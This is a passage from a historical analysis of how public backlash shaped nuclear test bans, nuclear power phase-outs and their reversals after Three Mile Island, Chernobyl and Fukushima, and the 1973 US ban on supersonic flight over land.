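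Meanwhile the moratorium weakened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again, though he promised to give notice first. Former president Truman and Nelson Rockefeller, a leading Republican, wanted underground tests to resume. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the negotiations made no further progress under Eisenhower. He advised Kennedy, his successor, to resume testing. Kennedy did not want to, but he approved preparations for new tests.

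At the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded about 50 bombs in the atmosphere in 60 days. One of them, at 50 megatons, was the largest in history. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests only. When the Soviet government refused, the United States resumed testing underground in September and carried out 20 such tests in six months.

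Public opinion gave Kennedy little reason not to resume underground tests, but in November 1961 more Americans opposed atmospheric tests than supported them. The weapons laboratories and the Joint Chiefs pressed for them anyway, opinion shifted in their favor over the winter, and Kennedy resumed atmospheric tests in the spring of 1962. The Joint Chiefs' 1954 warning had proved partly right, since the Soviet Union had prepared a large series of tests and ended the moratorium when it chose. But the moratorium had held for nearly three years without inspectors.

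### Why the treaty of 1963 lasted

On 5 August 1963 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country. According to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*, 116 countries eventually signed it.

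The treaty did not require inspectors on Soviet soil, the issue that had wrecked the earlier talks, because each side could detect the forbidden tests from outside the other's territory. A country considering cheating had to expect its rivals to find out within days. The moratorium, by contrast, had covered every kind of test, including the kind that nobody could reliably detect.

Underground testing also gave the weapons laboratories a substitute for testing in the atmosphere, and both the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after 1962 than before. By the usual counts, the United States carried out about 300 tests by the end of 1962 and more than 700 from then until it stopped in 1992. The Soviet Union carried out about 220 by the end of 1962 and nearly 500 afterwards. France and China did not sign the treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and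 China until 1980.

This made it much easier to win support for the treaty at home. A private count in 1963 suggested that a ban on all tests would fall ten votes short in the Senate. To win over the Joint Chiefs, Kennedy promised more underground testing and kept the country ready to resume atmospheric tests. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Opponents of fallout also got most of what they had asked for, and many stopped campaigning. Paul Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how the movement against nuclear weapons faded after 1963, although the number of weapons was still growing. In Downs's terms, the public never had to face the sacrifices the solution required, because nobody asked it to give up the bomb.

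Detection was only part of the reason the treaty lasted. Any signatory could leave with three months' notice, so governments stayed in it because they preferred to. Graham points out that both superpowers broke its terms many times with underground tests, and that few American politicians made an issue of it. He thinks the treaty was too popular to attack. A leak from an otherwise legal test was also easier to forgive than a bomb in the open air. And both countries had just finished enormous test series in 1961 and 1962, so they had less to lose by signing.

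### The dispute over public pressure

Most historians of the treaty treat public fear of fallout as a leading cause, and the National Security Archive and Los Alamos National Laboratory both say that the outcry over Bravo helped bring it about. Graham thinks this is largely wrong, at least for the American side. He notes that Eisenhower's policy on a test ban did not change for about three years after Bravo, while protest was growing. He also thinks the campaigners hurt their own cause. In the 1956 election Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, called for America to lead in stopping hydrogen bomb tests, which let Eisenhower attack him for wanting to disarm alone. Graham believes that support for a joint agreement, underground testing and the departure of officials who opposed a ban did more to influence Eisenhower than fear of fallout did.

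A survey after the treaty was signed also casts doubt on the idea of a mass movement. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) reports that only about 13 per cent of men and women opposed the treaty, but 47 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men had no opinion or had not heard of it.

Graham has good evidence of what ordinary Americans thought, but it may miss much of the pressure to stop testing. Eisenhower's Secretary of State cited world opinion when he came to support a test ban, and two of the studies Graham discusses credit foreign opinion with the 1958 decision to stop. Foreign opinion was most hostile in places like Japan and India, where fallout was a major concern. A campaign can also influence a president without majority support. Graham lists several ways Eisenhower's officials responded to the outcry, such as promising not to build larger hydrogen bombs and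 ordering studies of fallout. His own explanation also has a weak point. He shows that Kennedy's advisers did not know how popular a joint ban was until after they had settled for a limited one, so its popularity can't have guided that choice.

The terms of the treaty do not show whether the public forced it, either. It banned the tests that produced most of the fallout, as one would expect if public pressure had been decisive. But those were also the tests that other countries could detect, because their aircraft could collect the same debris that contaminated children's milk. Parents who feared fallout and generals who wanted a ban they could verify could therefore support the same terms.

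The third explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Afterwards, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted an agreement. Graham accepts that the crisis provided the final push, but finds little sign that it changed what Americans thought about a test ban. The terms also predated the crisis. Eisenhower had offered a limited ban in 1959, Kennedy had offered one in 1961, and the Americans had put forward a draft close to the final treaty in August 1962. The crisis probably explains why the Soviet government accepted a limited ban in 1963 after refusing it for four years, but the protests against fallout better explain why the United States had offered one.

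## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Commercial nuclear power grew quickly in the 1960s and early 1970s, when many people already feared radiation because of the debate over fallout. Accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 then damaged its reputation. People worldwide heard about each accident within days, but governments reacted very differently. Italy closed all its reactors within four years of Chernobyl, Germany closed its last one in 2023, and France kept building. Nuclear power is therefore the best available test of how much a backlash depends on the accident and how much on the country.

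### Three Mile Island and the American slowdown

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. The concrete building around the reactor contained almost all the radioactive material. Official estimates put the average dose for people in the area at about 1 millirem, less than a chest X-ray. Later studies mostly found no clear rise in cancer, although a few researchers think those estimates are too low. A presidential commission concluded that the most serious effect on health was mental stress.

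The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, stopped issuing operating licences while it worked out what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island. It issued the next one in February 1980, for low-power tests only, and the next full-power licence that August. The official pause therefore lasted less than a year and a half.

American reactor orders collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, although people often blame the accident for the period of about thirty years when utilities ordered no new reactors. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every one ordered after 1973. The 1973 oil crisis had slowed the growth in electricity use, so utilities no longer needed the plants, and high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for projects that took ten years.

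Reactors had also become much more expensive. According to Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, stricter safety requirements in the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the design work. Some authors conclude that economics, not protest, stopped the American programme. Kolb objects that the costs came partly from politics, because lawsuits and protests had pushed regulators to tighten the rules. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) offers some support for this, finding that reactors, but not coal plants, cost more to build in states with stronger pro-environmental politics. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* puts more of the blame on the industry for never solving its own technological and economic problems.

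In 1976, three years before the Three Mile Island accident, California passed a law that bars the state from approving a new nuclear plant until the federal government has approved a proven technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983, on the grounds that the state was guarding against the economic risks of unsolved waste storage. The moratorium would end if the federal government approved such a technology, but neither California nor a company that wants to build there can bring that about, and the federal government has never opened a permanent repository for high-level waste.

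The Three Mile Island accident stopped some plants that would otherwise have opened. Afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required emergency plans for the area around each reactor, which gave local authorities a new way to block plants. On Long Island, Suffolk County decided in 1983 that people could not safely evacuate the area around the Shoreham plant, and refused to take part in the planning. The owner finished the reactor, at a cost of several billion dollars, but never ran it commercially. Other utilities had to alter plants they had half built, which caused delays and added interest costs. Without the accident, the United States would probably have finished more of the reactors it had started, but new orders in the early 1980s still seem unlikely.

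The Commission next allowed construction of new reactors in February 2012, when it approved two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It approved two more in South Carolina a month later. By then 33 years had passed since the accident, but cost was still a problem. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) recounts that the estimate for the Georgia reactors rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and that the South Carolina utilities abandoned theirs in 2017. The Georgia reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, at a final cost of over $30 billion.

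### Chernobyl on both sides of the Rhine

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded because of operator errors and serious design flaws. The fire that followed released radioactive material for about nine days, and the wind carried it over much of Europe. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people, and estimates for all of Europe run to tens of thousands.

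Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, examined whether Chernobyl led to the same protest in neighbouring countries. They counted the anti-nuclear protests and their participants reported by one national newspaper in each of Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland between 1975 and 1989. After Chernobyl, the number of protests rose steeply only in Germany. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations. France had slightly more protests than before, but no significant rise in participation. In the Netherlands, the few rallies drew only a few dozen people each. Germans also demonstrated against a French plant at Cattenom, near the border, while people in France did not.

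They attribute the difference to what was already happening in each country. In Germany, a campaign against a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria, had brought 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month before Chernobyl. The Social Democrats opposed the plant and the Bavarian government was determined to finish it, so the protesters had powerful allies and an obvious target. The Dutch government, which was about to face an election, quickly postponed its decision on two new reactors. That October the Swiss government postponed a disputed plant at Kaiseraugst. Both governments defused the protest by temporarily removing its target. In France, all the major parties supported nuclear power. The French movement had been weak since 1981, when the Socialists took office and broke their promise to change nuclear policy.

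Federalism also strengthened the German reaction. The federal government said there was no acute danger to health, but several states and towns closed playgrounds and banned the sale of fresh vegetables. In France, officials told the public there was nothing to worry about, and no other authority contradicted them at first. The historian Karena Kalmbach gives the same explanation for the German debate in the Clean Energy Wire interview *Nuclear power wouldn't have stood a chance*. Her explanation fits Kasperson and colleagues' point about open disagreement among experts.

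The four countries received different doses, however. Koopmans and Duyvendak treat the differences in the first weeks as minor, but the first-year figures they cite are higher for Germany and Switzerland, which also had the most protest, than for France and the Netherlands. Evidence from Sweden suggests that exposure mattered. Mehic (2023), in *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents*, compared municipalities by the amount of radioactive caesium on the ground. After adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power, he found that people in the more contaminated areas were more likely to vote for the Green Party. Opposition to nuclear power also grew in those areas, mainly among people who followed the local media closely.

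Britain and France are a closer match, since they received comparable fallout and their governments gave similar reassurances. Kalmbach's *The Meanings of a Disaster* shows that Britain largely forgot Chernobyl, while in France it became a lasting symbol. The French came to believe that their government had lied about the fallout. Yet France kept its reactors, so a country can keep using a technology even after the public stops trusting what the government says about it.

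Koopmans and Duyvendak also compared opinion in eight countries with the fate of their nuclear programmes. In the table below, net opposition is the percentage of people who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share in 1988 | Net opposition, 1978 | Net opposition, 1987 |
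| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France | 68% | 70% | 2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | 12 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | −2 | 10 |
| Germany | 47% | 34% | 11 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 26 | 27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | 46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | 49 |

In 1978 the French and the Belgians were more hostile to nuclear power than the Italians and the Danes, but France and Belgium built their reactors anyway. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that public opinion mostly followed events. People who could not stop the reactors got used to them, and people who saw a programme fail took the failure as proof that something was wrong with it. Denmark fits this explanation well, because its parliament dropped nuclear power from its energy plans in 1985, before Chernobyl. Italy fits less well, because its voters had turned against nuclear power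 by 1987, before the government closed the plants. The two polls were also nine years apart, so they can't show how much of the change in opinion came from Chernobyl.

### Why some programmes shrank

Kolb studied 18 wealthy democracies in the years before Chernobyl, so his results show what opponents could achieve without a disaster on that scale. He criticised the use of plans from 1974 because France, Belgium and others raised their targets after the oil crisis. Instead, he went through each country's programme and calculated the share of reactors it had intended to run that were cancelled or shut down. He then checked which features of the countries were associated with large cuts.

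Stronger protest movements were not significantly more successful. France, Germany, Switzerland and the United States had some of the strongest movements, but these had moderate success at best. Movements did best where political leaders disagreed about nuclear power and where the public opposed it. They also did better in countries that had planned reactors but not built any, such as Denmark, Ireland and Norway, where governments had spent little and could cancel the plans cheaply. In the other 14 countries, movements also did better if the political system offered many points of access, such as referendums, federalism and strong courts.

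These are only correlations across 18 cases, and several of the possible causes occur together. Disagreement among politicians may also be partly a result of protest. Kolb therefore looked at individual countries as well, and compared the French and German courts. French law let judges examine little more than procedure, and opponents who sued over more than 14 planned plants between 1975 and 1981 almost always lost. A German law of 1976 required every safety precaution that science and technology allowed, which gave judges much more to rule on. In 1977 German courts stopped work on four plants.

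German opponents rarely won their lawsuits in the end, and only one plant, at Mülheim-Kärlich, closed because of a court ruling. But the delays were expensive. A 1981 study cited by Kolb estimated that German nuclear electricity cost 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, and would have cost 6.1 without the court orders and changes in safety rules. During the lawsuits, electricity use grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so they cancelled plants they no longer needed. Opponents can therefore stop a project without winning a case if delay costs the builder enough.

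*The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a chapter in a volume edited by Wolfgang Müller and Paul Thurner, compares polls, protests and Green parties across Western Europe. It argues that neither a critical public nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy. Austria shows how much can depend on a single decision by politicians. In 1978 the governing Social Democrats called a referendum on a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, expecting to win. They lost by 50.47 to 49.53 per cent, and the reactor never ran. Kolb thinks they would have won if leading conservatives had not campaigned for a no vote.

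### Did Chernobyl stop reactor construction?

Makarin and colleagues give the accident a much larger role. In a conference paper they label preliminary, they track the number of operating reactors in the 34 countries that ever built one and compare each country's yearly growth before and after Chernobyl. Depending on how they adjust for income and for trends that differ between countries, the average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year after the accident. In the 15 democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, the drop was 0.7 to 1.2 a year. In the other countries it was at most 0.3.

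They suggest that democracies reacted more strongly because coal, oil and gas interests exploited public fear. In the United States, they matched fossil-fuel companies' campaign contributions with votes in Congress from 1979 to 2014. Members who received more of this money were less likely to vote for nuclear power after Chernobyl, especially on close votes, but not before it. The companies also gave more after the accident, though this estimate is imprecise. Newspapers that had depended more on fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles than others. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often, but did not speak more about health or the environment in general.

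This is decent evidence that rival industries used the accident, but weaker evidence that they or the accident stopped the reactors, mainly because of timing. The paper counts running reactors, and a reactor starts running about ten years after a utility orders it. American utilities placed their last orders in 1978, so growth had to stop around 1990 whatever happened in Ukraine. They also finished more than 20 reactors after Chernobyl. Both facts count against the conclusion that *The Unseen Fallout* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), by the economist Alex Tabarrok, draws from the paper, which is that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States.

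There is no comparison group either, because every country heard about Chernobyl. Anything else that changed in 1986 could explain part of the drop, including that year's collapse in oil prices. France had also nearly completed the nuclear programme it began in 1974. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of this work, found that longer construction delays drove the slowdown in democracies. Delays are a more plausible effect of the accident, because regulators could still change the rules for plants already under construction. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes the accident as just one factor in the industry's decline, and the record of reactor orders supports that view.

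### Italy, Germany and Japan close their reactors

Italy held a referendum in November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl. Large majorities abolished the state's power to override local councils that refused a plant, the payments to councils that accepted one, and the national electricity company's right to join nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions asked whether to close the reactors, but the government took the result as a verdict on nuclear power itself and closed the last plants by 1990. They had produced only a small share of the country's electricity, which Italy could replace by burning more oil and gas and buying power from France, much of it nuclear.

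Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new reactors, and its opponents forced a second referendum for June 2011. Three months before the vote, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. About 55 per cent of the Italian electorate voted, and about 94 per cent of those voters rejected Berlusconi's plan. The ballot also included questions on water privatisation and Berlusconi's protection from prosecution, which probably brought out more of his opponents.

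Germany moved much more slowly. Kalmbach told Clean Energy Wire that no German reactor closed immediately after Chernobyl, and that new ones would have had no chance in the long run even without the accident, because the anti-nuclear movement was already so strong. The Social Democrats and Greens won power in 1998 and in 2002 passed a phase-out law that banned new plants and limited the operating lives of existing ones. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended those operating lives by an average of 12 years. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, she suspended the extension for three months, and the seven oldest reactors shut down.

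The German government said it would use the three-month moratorium to review safety. Its technical advisers found that German plants had better protection against floods and power failures than Fukushima, but an ethics commission that Merkel appointed recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years. Her party had also lost the state of Baden-Württemberg in late March, after governing it for 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close all the reactors by the end of 2022. The last three ran until 15 April 2023, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused a gas shortage.

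Chernobyl had released far more radiation than Fukushima, and much closer to Germany, but Fukushima had more effect on Merkel's government. This was partly because opponents of nuclear power had already won a phase-out once and needed only to restore it. Kalmbach suggests another reason in her book. Western Europeans could tell themselves in 1986 that such accidents happened only in the Soviet Union, but in 2011 they reasoned that if one could happen in a country as well organised as Japan, it could happen to them.

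France had no comparable political opening. It also had no ready substitute for nuclear power, which supplied about three quarters of its electricity. A 2015 law set a target of cutting that share to half by 2025, but parliament postponed the target and then dropped it in 2023. Only one plant, Fessenheim, closed in the meantime.

After Fukushima, Japan had a de facto moratorium on nuclear power, though it never passed a ban. It had 54 reactors before the accident, and operators had to shut each one regularly for inspection. After the accident, local leaders would not agree to restarts. Governors had no clear legal right to refuse, but by custom the companies waited for their consent. By May 2012 every reactor was idle, and a new regulator set up that year wrote much stricter rules. Apart from two reactors that ran for about a year, none restarted until August 2015. The moratorium kept far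 more reactors idle than Germany closed by law.

### What the closures cost

The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima. More than 2,300 people in the prefecture, many of them old or ill, died from the hardships of the evacuation and its aftermath. Halting the reactors elsewhere in Japan may also have caused deaths. Utilities replaced nuclear power with imported fuel, and electricity prices rose. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) found that people then used less heating and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated about 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014, before most of the country had restarted any reactors.

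Fuel was expensive worldwide in those years, so not all of the rise in prices came from the halt. The extra deaths far exceed the accident's known deaths from radiation, but not the deaths from the evacuation, so the study's comparison depends on which are counted. Japan could also have avoided some of the extra deaths without running reactors it considered unsafe, for example by helping poor households pay for heating.

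For Germany, Makarin and colleagues cite Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), who compared actual electricity production after 2011 with a prediction of production had the reactors stayed open. Coal and gas plants replaced much of the lost nuclear output. They estimated the cost at three to eight billion euros a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version of the paper estimated about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year, so the result is sensitive to the method.

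Defenders of the phase-out answer that wind and solar power grew quickly enough to replace the lost electricity, and that the decision to leave nuclear power encouraged that growth. The first claim is largely true, but Germany could have used them to close coal plants sooner. The defenders' stronger argument is that closing reactors removes a small chance of a very large disaster. With so few meltdowns to learn from, nobody can estimate that benefit well, and Makarin and colleagues say that they could not either.

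Their own estimate of the harm is by far the largest. They calculate that the world has 389 fewer reactors because of Chernobyl and that each new plant would have saved about 816,000 years of life through cleaner air, for a total of about 318 million years. They warn against taking this total literally because their pollution data begin only in 2001. The 389 figure also has the timing problem described above. And they seem to have multiplied a number of reactors by the years of life saved per plant, which would inflate the total because plants often have several reactors.

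The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because coal smoke kills people every year and a working reactor emits almost none. Makarin and colleagues also found that the halt in new construction after Chernobyl raised the average age of reactors in democracies by nearly four years relative to other countries. Older reactors have more accidents, so a halt that people wanted for safety may have made the existing reactors somewhat less safe.

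### The return to nuclear power

Ukraine was the first country to reverse its moratorium. Its parliament halted new reactors in 1990, after huge protests. According to The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*, the protests were so large because they were also directed against Soviet rule. Independence then removed that motive, and the new country was desperately short of energy. Parliament lifted the moratorium in 1993, and reactors now supply about half of Ukraine's electricity. Because Chernobyl is in Ukraine, this early reversal suggests that closeness to an accident doesn't determine how long a halt lasts.

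Switzerland has changed its nuclear policy several times. Voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants in 1990 and, after it expired, refused to renew it in 2003. The government turned against nuclear power after Fukushima, and in 2017 voters approved a law that bans new plants but lets existing ones run for as long as they are safe. In August 2025 the government asked parliament to lift that ban. If parliament agrees, opponents can force another referendum.

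Most of the other reversals came after 2022. Belgium passed a law in 2003 banning new reactors and requiring existing ones to close after 40 years. Three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep two reactors open for another ten years, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions. The owner still closed two more reactors that autumn, as planned. In Italy, Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill in October 2025 that would allow it to write new rules for nuclear power, despite the two referendums. The bill still needed parliament's approval.

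The US states of Wisconsin, Kentucky, Montana and West Virginia repealed their restrictions on new reactors between 2016 and 2022. Illinois, which gets about half its electricity from reactors, allowed small new ones in 2023 and large ones in January 2026. California kept its 1976 law on waste, but in 2022 the legislature voted to let the state's last nuclear plant, Diablo Canyon, run until 2030 instead of closing in 2025. The owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed it in 2019 because it was losing money, and is now preparing to restart it.

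Growing distance from the accidents does not by itself explain why so many governments acted soon after the invasion. Russian gas, which Europe had relied on as a substitute for nuclear power, suddenly became scarce and expensive. Governments also wanted to cut carbon emissions, and more recently they have expected data centres to need much more electricity. In Downs's terms, people began to notice the cost of the halt. An April 2023 poll for the German broadcaster ARD found that 59 per cent of Germans thought closing the last reactors was wrong. In Japan, an Asahi Shimbun poll that year found, for the first time since Fukushima, that a majority favoured restarting reactors.

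American polls also suggest that energy prices affect support for nuclear power at least as much as accidents do. In Gallup's surveys, support fell from 62 per cent in 2010 to 57 per cent in 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident, and then to 44 per cent in 2016, when oil and gas had become cheap. Makarin and colleagues cite the fall from 2010 to 2016 as an effect of Fukushima, but most of it came after 2012. By 2025 support was back at 61 per cent.

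Not every country has returned to nuclear power. Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about three quarters of voters supported restarting it if regulators found it safe, but the votes in favour fell short of the minimum needed to pass.

How far a country can return to nuclear power depends a good deal on what it did with its reactors. Japan's operators kept many of theirs in working order. In 2025 the government dropped its goal of relying on nuclear power as little as possible, and in January 2026 the owner of the Fukushima plant restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the largest nuclear plant in the world. That month Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's exit from nuclear power a serious strategic mistake. The Bundestag could repeal the ban with a simple majority, but the owners have been dismantling the reactors and have shown no interest in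 running them again.

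## Sonic booms and the ban on supersonic flight over land

Italy and Germany gave up nuclear power after accidents in other countries, but no accident prompted the American ban on supersonic airliners over land. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying in the United States, issued the ban in 1973, before any supersonic airliner had carried a paying passenger, and it is still in force.

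An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that merge on their way down into two sudden jumps in air pressure. People on the ground hear these as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies faster than sound and spreads for miles on either side, so it reaches everyone along the route, almost none of whom benefit from the flight.

Fallout became a public issue only after scientists had measured it. Nobody needed a scientist to tell them that their windows were rattling.

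### Six months over Oklahoma City

In the early 1960s the American government planned a supersonic transport, or SST, to compete with Concorde, which Britain and France were developing together. The FAA needed to know how many sonic booms people would put up with. According to Gizmodo, 150 supersonic flights over St. Louis in 1961 and 1962 led to about 5,000 complaints and 1,624 damage claims.

For a longer test, the FAA chose Oklahoma City, which had a major air force base. One in four jobs there was in aircraft manufacturing, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014). The agency did not consult residents or their elected officials, but the Chamber of Commerce held a dinner to celebrate.

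Between 3 February and 30 July 1964, military aircraft produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, usually eight a day and never at night. Residents made 655 complaints in the first week. Borsky's official survey report, *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*, records about 12,400 complaint calls and 4,530 damage claims in total. The government paid only 229 people a total of $12,845, according to Jalopnik's *Why The Air Force Bombarded Oklahoma City With Sonic Booms*. The test ran for almost exactly the six months officials had announced, although Jalopnik claims that the backlash ended it early.

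Borsky's team interviewed almost 3,000 adults three times, asking whether they could learn to live with eight booms a day indefinitely. The share who thought they could fell from 91 per cent in the first round to 81 per cent in the second and 73 per cent in the third. The share who were more than a little annoyed rose from 37 to 56 per cent. Complaints greatly understated the annoyance, because only about one annoyed person in twelve ever called the FAA, and 70 per cent of residents did not know where to call.

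These figures leave out the 29 per cent of residents who thought it improper to complain even if the booms annoyed them. Borsky suspected that they were hiding their real feelings. They had reported less annoyance than other residents, so leaving them out made the results look worse for the airliner.

The decline in acceptance is harder to interpret because the FAA was making the booms stronger. Near the flight path, the typical jump in pressure rose from 1.13 to 1.60 pounds per square foot. Borsky thought this explained most of the extra annoyance, and he had decent evidence. Later in the test, booms farther from the path were as strong as those near it had been at the start, and people there were about as annoyed as people near the path had been. But a commentary printed with the report, co-written by the FAA official in charge of the SST, noted that reactions did not ease when the agency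 planned weaker booms for part of July. Some people may have been getting tired of the booms.

Seventy-three per cent is a large majority, but conditions in Oklahoma City favoured acceptance. Among residents who believed that the country needed the airliner and that local booms were unavoidable, 92 per cent could accept them at the end of the tests, compared with 57 per cent of those with the least favourable views. Everyone also knew that the booms would stop in July. If airlines had flown these aircraft across the whole country, even a quarter of the people under the routes would have been many millions. The commentary raised, but did not answer, the question of how large a majority the government would need before it could call a level of noise acceptable.

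### How opponents stopped the American airliner

*The Great Boomdoggle*, a historian's paper on the campaign, divides the opposition into three phases. Until 1966 it was largely the work of the Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, then took the lead, and from 1970 a Coalition Against the SST led the fight in Congress.

Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in early 1967. It started with nine members, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Protest Blossoms as Sonic Booms*, and he wrote its press releases in the evenings after work at a particle accelerator. The League urged its members to write to local newspapers and Congress, and later published a handbook against the airliner. Further test flights over American cities helped the League recruit, because people who had heard a boom were easy to persuade.

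Its strategy was to cut off the money. The Harvard Crimson's *Here Comes the Boom* explains that the federal government was to pay most of the first aircraft's $1 billion cost in instalments. Congress had to approve each one, so opponents had a chance to block the funding every year.

John Volpe, the Secretary of Transportation, promised that the airliner would not fly supersonically over land until the boom was within "acceptable limits", though American Heritage's *Here Comes Superplane* pointed out that he had not defined them. In April 1970 the FAA proposed a formal ban. Shurcliff did not trust such promises, because he expected that once airlines owned the aircraft, they would press for more routes and get them.

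In March 1971 the House of Representatives narrowly voted to end the funding, and the Senate did the same by 51 votes to 46. An attempt to revive the programme failed that May. Boeing, the builder, had not completed a prototype. Congress had abandoned the programme without banning supersonic airliners. Any company could still legally build one, but none would do it without public money.

### Noise or money

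*Advice and Dissent*, a study of scientists who advised the government and the public, concludes that widespread opposition stopped the SST, which people saw as both a waste of taxpayers' money and a public nuisance. The two complaints are hard to separate because the noise added to the cost. An airliner that can fly at supersonic speed only over oceans has fewer routes, so airlines buy fewer of them, and the price of each has to cover more of the development cost.

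Supersonic airliners also struggled for reasons that had little to do with noise. Boeing's first design, with wings that swung back in flight, proved too heavy, and the company had to start again. Concorde burned at least as much fuel as a jumbo jet to carry about a quarter as many passengers. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, two months before the FAA issued its rule. They could see the ban coming and doubted that the aircraft could make money. Within a year, oil prices had roughly quadrupled.

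The Soviet Union provides a rough test of whether supersonic airliners would have succeeded without a ban, because it allowed its own, the Tu-144, to fly at supersonic speed over land. The Tu-144 made 55 passenger flights between Moscow and Alma-Ata over about seven months from late 1977, then stopped carrying passengers. Being allowed to fly over land was not enough to keep it in service, but it was also unreliable and expensive, so a better aircraft might have succeeded.

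The boom probably mattered most for getting opponents organised and ruling out routes across the continent. The poor finances then gave members of Congress who cared little about noise a reason to vote no. Without the boom, the United States would probably have finished its prototypes, but airlines seem unlikely to have bought many of the aircraft after oil prices rose.

### What the 1973 rule prohibits

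The rule, which took effect on 27 April 1973, forbids civil aircraft from flying faster than the speed of sound (Mach 1) over the United States and its territorial waters without special authorisation. It does not cover military aircraft. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) traces the ban to a "significant public backlash" among people who had heard the test flights.

Some people wanted the agency to forbid even test flights. It refused on the grounds that a ban on testing would in effect abandon the technology. It allowed supersonic tests in designated areas if the applicant could show that testing over the ocean would not be adequate. An operator could also fly at supersonic speed outside those areas after proving that no measurable boom would reach the ground under any foreseeable conditions. The agency explained in the Federal Register that the burden of proof lay with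 whoever wanted to fly, and that the public should not have to bear the risk of being disturbed.

Manufacturers asked for a limit on the boom instead of on speed. The FAA replied that nobody knew what level of boom was acceptable, and that none of the companies had offered evidence for a particular level. Pilots also had no instrument that showed how loud their boom was on the ground, whereas every fast aircraft had one that showed its Mach number. Given what anyone knew in 1973, a speed limit was a reasonable choice.

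The agency admitted that there was no emergency, but it acted early so that companies would not design aircraft expecting it to eventually permit booms over land. The timing made the ban much easier to keep, because in 1973 no American company had a supersonic airliner. Germany, by contrast, had to close working reactors with owners, employees and customers.

### Concorde in New York and after the crash

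Concorde began passenger flights in January 1976. The American rule required it to slow below the speed of sound before it reached the coast, so the dispute over its landing rights was about engine noise near airports. That March the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs Kennedy airport, barred it from landing there. Residents drove slowly around the airport in convoys to block traffic.

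The airlines sued, and in 1977 the federal courts ruled that the Port Authority could not go on excluding Concorde while it put off setting a reasonable noise standard. The Supreme Court declined to intervene, and flights to New York began that November, after a halt of about twenty months. Concorde could keep within the airport's existing noise limit, partly by turning away from houses soon after take-off. The FAA's speed limit, by contrast, applied no matter how quiet an aircraft's boom was.

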